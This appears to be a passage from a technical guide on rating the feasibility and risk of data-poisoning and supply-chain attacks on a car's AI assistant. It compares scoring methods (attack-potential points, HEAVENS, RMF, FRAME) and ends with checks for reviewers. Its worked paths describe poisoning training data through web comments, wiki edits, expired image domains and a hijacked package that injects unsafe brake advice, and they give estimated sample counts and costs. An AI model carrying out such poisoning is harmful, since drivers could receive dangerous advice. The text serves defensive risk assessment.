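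**A package release.** The attacker takes over a popular package that passes questions to language models, and publishes a version that adds "it is safe to keep driving" to any answer about brakes. This takes up to a month (4) and requires an expert (6). The added rule works in any product, so the attacker needs no inside information (0). A release that stays online for two hours is certain to reach an hourly build, so the window is unlimited (0). An ordinary computer is enough (0).

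| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web comments | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 | High |
| Expired domain | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Wiki edits | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High |
| Contractor's data | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Package release | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | High |

A threat takes the feasibility rating of its most feasible path. Xie and Wang (2026) call this the principle of the weakest link in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*. This threat's feasibility is therefore high, and because its impact is severe, its risk value is 5, the maximum.

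Four of the paths would get a risk value of 5 if the assessor rated them separately, so the risk value doesn't help the car maker decide which to deal with first. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* has the same problem, because its five quite different attacks all score 5. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give a finer scale that splits the high band into sums of 0–9 and 10–13. The expired domain is the only path in the easiest group on that scale, which is a good reason to start there.

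### What happens if the wait counts as work

Every path except the package release has a wait of about a year or more before the cars go on sale. If the assessor entered that wait as elapsed time, the expired domain would score 19 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 23, which is a low feasibility rating. The comments would score 27, the wiki edits 30 and the contractor's data 33, which are all very low ratings. The package release would stay at 10 because it reaches the servers within an hour.

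The overall threat would still be rated high because of the package, so nobody would notice the mistake from the final risk value. But the car maker would probably spend its whole security budget on software packages and ignore an attack that costs about $100 in domain registrations.

### Which ratings hold when the levels change

Experts choose different levels for the same attack, and Röttgermann and colleagues note that a numerical scale can't remove that uncertainty. A simple test is to raise or lower one factor at a time by one level and see whether the rating changes.

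| Path | Original sum | Sums after one change | Changes that alter the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web comments | 12 | 8 to 25 | 5 of 9 |
| Expired domain | 5 | 2 to 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Wiki edits | 12 | 8 to 18 | 5 of 9 |
| Contractor's data | 15 | 11 to 21 | 5 of 10 |
| Package release | 10 | 7 to 23 | 2 of 7 |

The expired-domain path would still be rated high even if the assessor had set any two of its levels one step too low. Its rating is enough to keep the whole threat rated high, however a reviewer rates the other paths.

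The comments and the wiki edits are one point below the limit of 13, so raising any factor by one level takes them out of the high band. If the contractor delivered data every month, the window for that data would be easy and its sum would fall to 12, which is in the high band. The rating of the package release depends most on the interval between builds. With a daily build, a release that lasts two hours would usually not get into the product, so the window would be difficult and the sum would rise to 20, which is in the low band.

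#### The number of comments and the choice of time scale

The most uncertain number in the rating is how many poisoned samples the brake advice needs. If the attacker can post 1,000 comments a day, they can post 30,000 in a month, of which about 1,200 end up in the training data. If the brake advice needs more than 1,200 samples, the work takes longer than a month and the time score rises from 4 to 17. This raises the sum from 12 to 25 and changes the path's feasibility from high to very low.

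Published versions of the time scale disagree about this step. The following table shows the same comment attack with five months of posting.

| Source of the time scale | Points for five months | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and Hou | 17 | 25 | Very low |
| Abouelnaga and Jakobs | 10 | 18 | Medium |
| Pickford and colleagues | 4 | 12 | High |

Xie and Wang give another version, in which 4 points cover up to three months instead of one. This is probably a misprint, but an assessor who copied it would rate two months of posting high instead of very low.

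The definitions differ as well. Pickford and colleagues define the time column as the time since an attack was published, and the window as the time needed to complete it. Read literally, this means the expired-domain method, public since February 2023, would gain points every year, even though publication made it easier to copy. A rating sheet should therefore state which scale and definitions the assessor used.

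Some papers also criticize the points method itself. *PSP Framework* (2023) objects that the standard's fixed weights can't be adjusted to a particular vehicle network and may produce misleading results. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality.

HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time, is a useful second check. With the conversion that Röttgermann and colleagues proposed, only the rating for the wiki edits changes, from high to medium. The comments, the expired domain and the package stay high, and the contractor's data stays medium.

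### The expired domain after a verified control

Suppose the publisher of the image index recorded a cryptographic hash of each picture when collecting it, and the encoder's supplier turns on the hash check for the March download. The supplier should show that the check works. It could add a picture on its own website to the index, replace the picture, and run the download. If the program discards the replacement, the assessor can give credit for the control.

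An attacker who buys a domain now has no way to get a picture into the training data. The assessor raises the window to its highest level, and the sum becomes 1 + 3 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 14, which is medium, a strange result for an attack that no longer works. Xie and Wang label the highest window level "difficult/none", so no access adds 10 points, the same as poor access. Because the method adds its factors, low scores on the others can outweigh a complete lack of access.

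It's better to mark the path as closed, attach the test result, and rate whatever variant remains. Here, that would be a picture that somebody replaced before the publisher calculated the hashes.

Closing this path doesn't lower the threat's rating, because the package release, the comments and the wiki edits are still rated high. A three-day wait before installing new packages would raise the sum for the package release to 20. If the car maker also chose a model whose publisher removes web comments and uses delayed Wikipedia snapshots, the comment path would close and the sum for the wiki edits would rise to 18. The most feasible remaining paths would then be rated medium, and the risk value would fall from 5 to 4. The car maker can introduce the package wait itself, but it needs evidence from the model's publisher for the other controls.

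### RMF: measuring the attack instead of judging it

In *RMF* (2024), Schröder and Breier tried to replace an assessor's judgement with measurements. They planted a backdoor in a small neural network that recognises German road signs, ran the attack on a desktop computer, and recorded how much effort it took.

| What they recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack steps | 21 |
| Time to train and run the model with the attack | 1,037 seconds |
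| Hardware use | 9% of the processor and 8,138 MB of graphics memory |
| Accuracy | 0.94 with the original data, 0.06 with the poisoned data |

A step is a partial goal, such as choosing a backdoor or training a stand-in model. Ten of the steps concern what the attacker must know, six the attacker's goal, and five whether the attack aims at a specific wrong label or a random one. Schröder and Breier didn't combine the steps, seconds and hardware use into a single effort value, because they found no common measure for them. They also had no figures for other attacks to compare with.

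These measurements can support parts of a feasibility rating. For instance, they show that an attacker can poison a small image model with standard equipment. But the 1,037 seconds cover only the program's run time and exclude the time needed to develop the attack. An assessor who copied that number into the time column would enter 0 points for work that may have taken weeks.

The larger gap concerns access to the training data. The attacker in the experiment poisoned half of the training images, and none of the steps that *RMF* names involves getting them into the dataset. To do the same to the assistant's encoder, an attacker would have to replace half of a public web dataset. In LAION-400M, one of the datasets with expired domains, $1,000 buys control of about 0.05% of the images. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an outsider could carry out the attack.

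The damage score also needs care, and the accuracy figures are safer to use. Schröder and Breier report a damage score of 4.62, which they say they got by subtracting each of the poisoned model's quality measures from 1 and adding the results. The four measures they print give only 3.89, and four such values can't add up to more than 4.

### FRAME: multiplying the conditions

Shapira and colleagues do arrive at a single number. Their framework, FRAME, multiplies the system owner's answers to the questions that matter for the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1:

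F = answer₁ × answer₂ × … × answerₙ

The framework then takes the logarithm and rescales it so that the least feasible attack on the product gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

N = (ln(F + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among all the attacks considered. The last step multiplies N by the attack's success rate in published experiments, *R*, and by its impact, *I*:

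risk = 10 × N × R × I

FRAME scores digital and physical ways of triggering the attack separately, then combines the scores before it applies the impact. The formula above is for an attack that can be triggered in only one of these ways.

#### The expired domain in FRAME

FRAME would treat the expired domain as data poisoning prepared on a stand-in for the real model. The owner answers questions about how easily the attacker can alter the training data or find similar data, how well the developer checks the data, and how often the developer retrains the model, among other things. If nine conditions apply and each answer is 0.8, then F = 0.8⁹, or about 0.13.

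The resulting N depends on the other attacks. If the easiest has an F of 1 and the hardest an F of 0.01, N is 0.56. If the hardest is instead impossible and ε is one in a million, N is 0.85. With the 60% success rate from the experiment on replaced images and the worst possible impact (I = 1), the risk is 3.4 in the first case and 5.1 in the second, although nothing about the expired domain has changed. FRAME's scores can therefore rank attacks on one product, but they aren't suitable for comparing two products.

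This calculation corrects what looks like an error in the paper's impact formula. The printed formula multiplies together the values of 1 minus each severity, so the worst possible impact would give I = 0 and therefore no risk. According to the text, the score should rise with severity, so the intended formula is presumably 1 minus that product.

FRAME's 18 factors include neither elapsed time nor window of opportunity, so an assessor can't count the attacker's waiting time as effort. But the question about retraining could have a similar effect, because an owner who rarely retrains may give a low answer. That would lower the rated risk, even though the expired-domain attack needs only one download.

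FRAME handles a closed path better than the points method does. If the attacker can't alter the training data at all, the answer to FRAME's question about altering it is 0 and so is the risk, whereas the points method still gives medium. But the question covers all of a model's training data, so the encoder's owner could answer 0 only after closing every other path too. FRAME also wouldn't distinguish the web comments from the wiki edits, because both alter the language model's training data. It has no entry for the package release, because its list covers attacks on machine learning rather than malicious code.

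Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, and three experts gave its accuracy an average of 9 out of 10. The experts had already seen FRAME's rankings when they rated them, which may have influenced their scores. The success rates also need checking, because a language model extracted them from research papers, and 50 records that the researchers checked by hand had an average accuracy score of 0.8.

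### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a finished rating can find the most damaging mistakes without repeating the whole assessment.

**The rating may count waiting as work.** A score of 17 or 19 points for time is a warning sign when the attacker is rated proficient and the equipment standard. The reviewer should ask what the attacker does during those months and leave out any spent only waiting. In the worked example, this correction brings the expired domain from 23 points back to 5.

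A sample count does not prove that an attacker has access, so a rating that cites one should also estimate how many attempts fail. For the assistant, getting 250 samples into the training data would take 6,300 comments or 3,850 edits. If the sheet gives only the figure of 250, its score for elapsed time is probably too low. The reviewer should also check that the count comes from an experiment on a similar behaviour.

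The download log should show how many files the program rejected because their hashes didn't match. Even pictures that have only been resized or cropped fail this check, so if the log for an old web dataset shows no rejected files, the hashes were almost certainly not verified.

**The assessor rated only the deployed interface.** Xie and Wang tell assessors to find attack paths by starting from the product's external connections, such as its USB port, Bluetooth and diagnostic socket. An assessor who followed this procedure for the assistant would find none of the five paths, which start at a website, a contractor's office and a package registry. The reviewer should look for a second diagram that shows where the data, weights and software come from. Without one, a "difficult" window may mean only that the finished car is well protected.

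**A lack of known incidents is not a reason to rate feasibility as low.** None of the five factors measures how often an attack has happened. A lack of incidents can still affect the rating for elapsed time, which Xie and Wang explain partly by whether attackers already exploit a weakness widely. If the sheet gives "no known incidents" as the reason for a level, the reviewer should ask for a different reason or lower the points.
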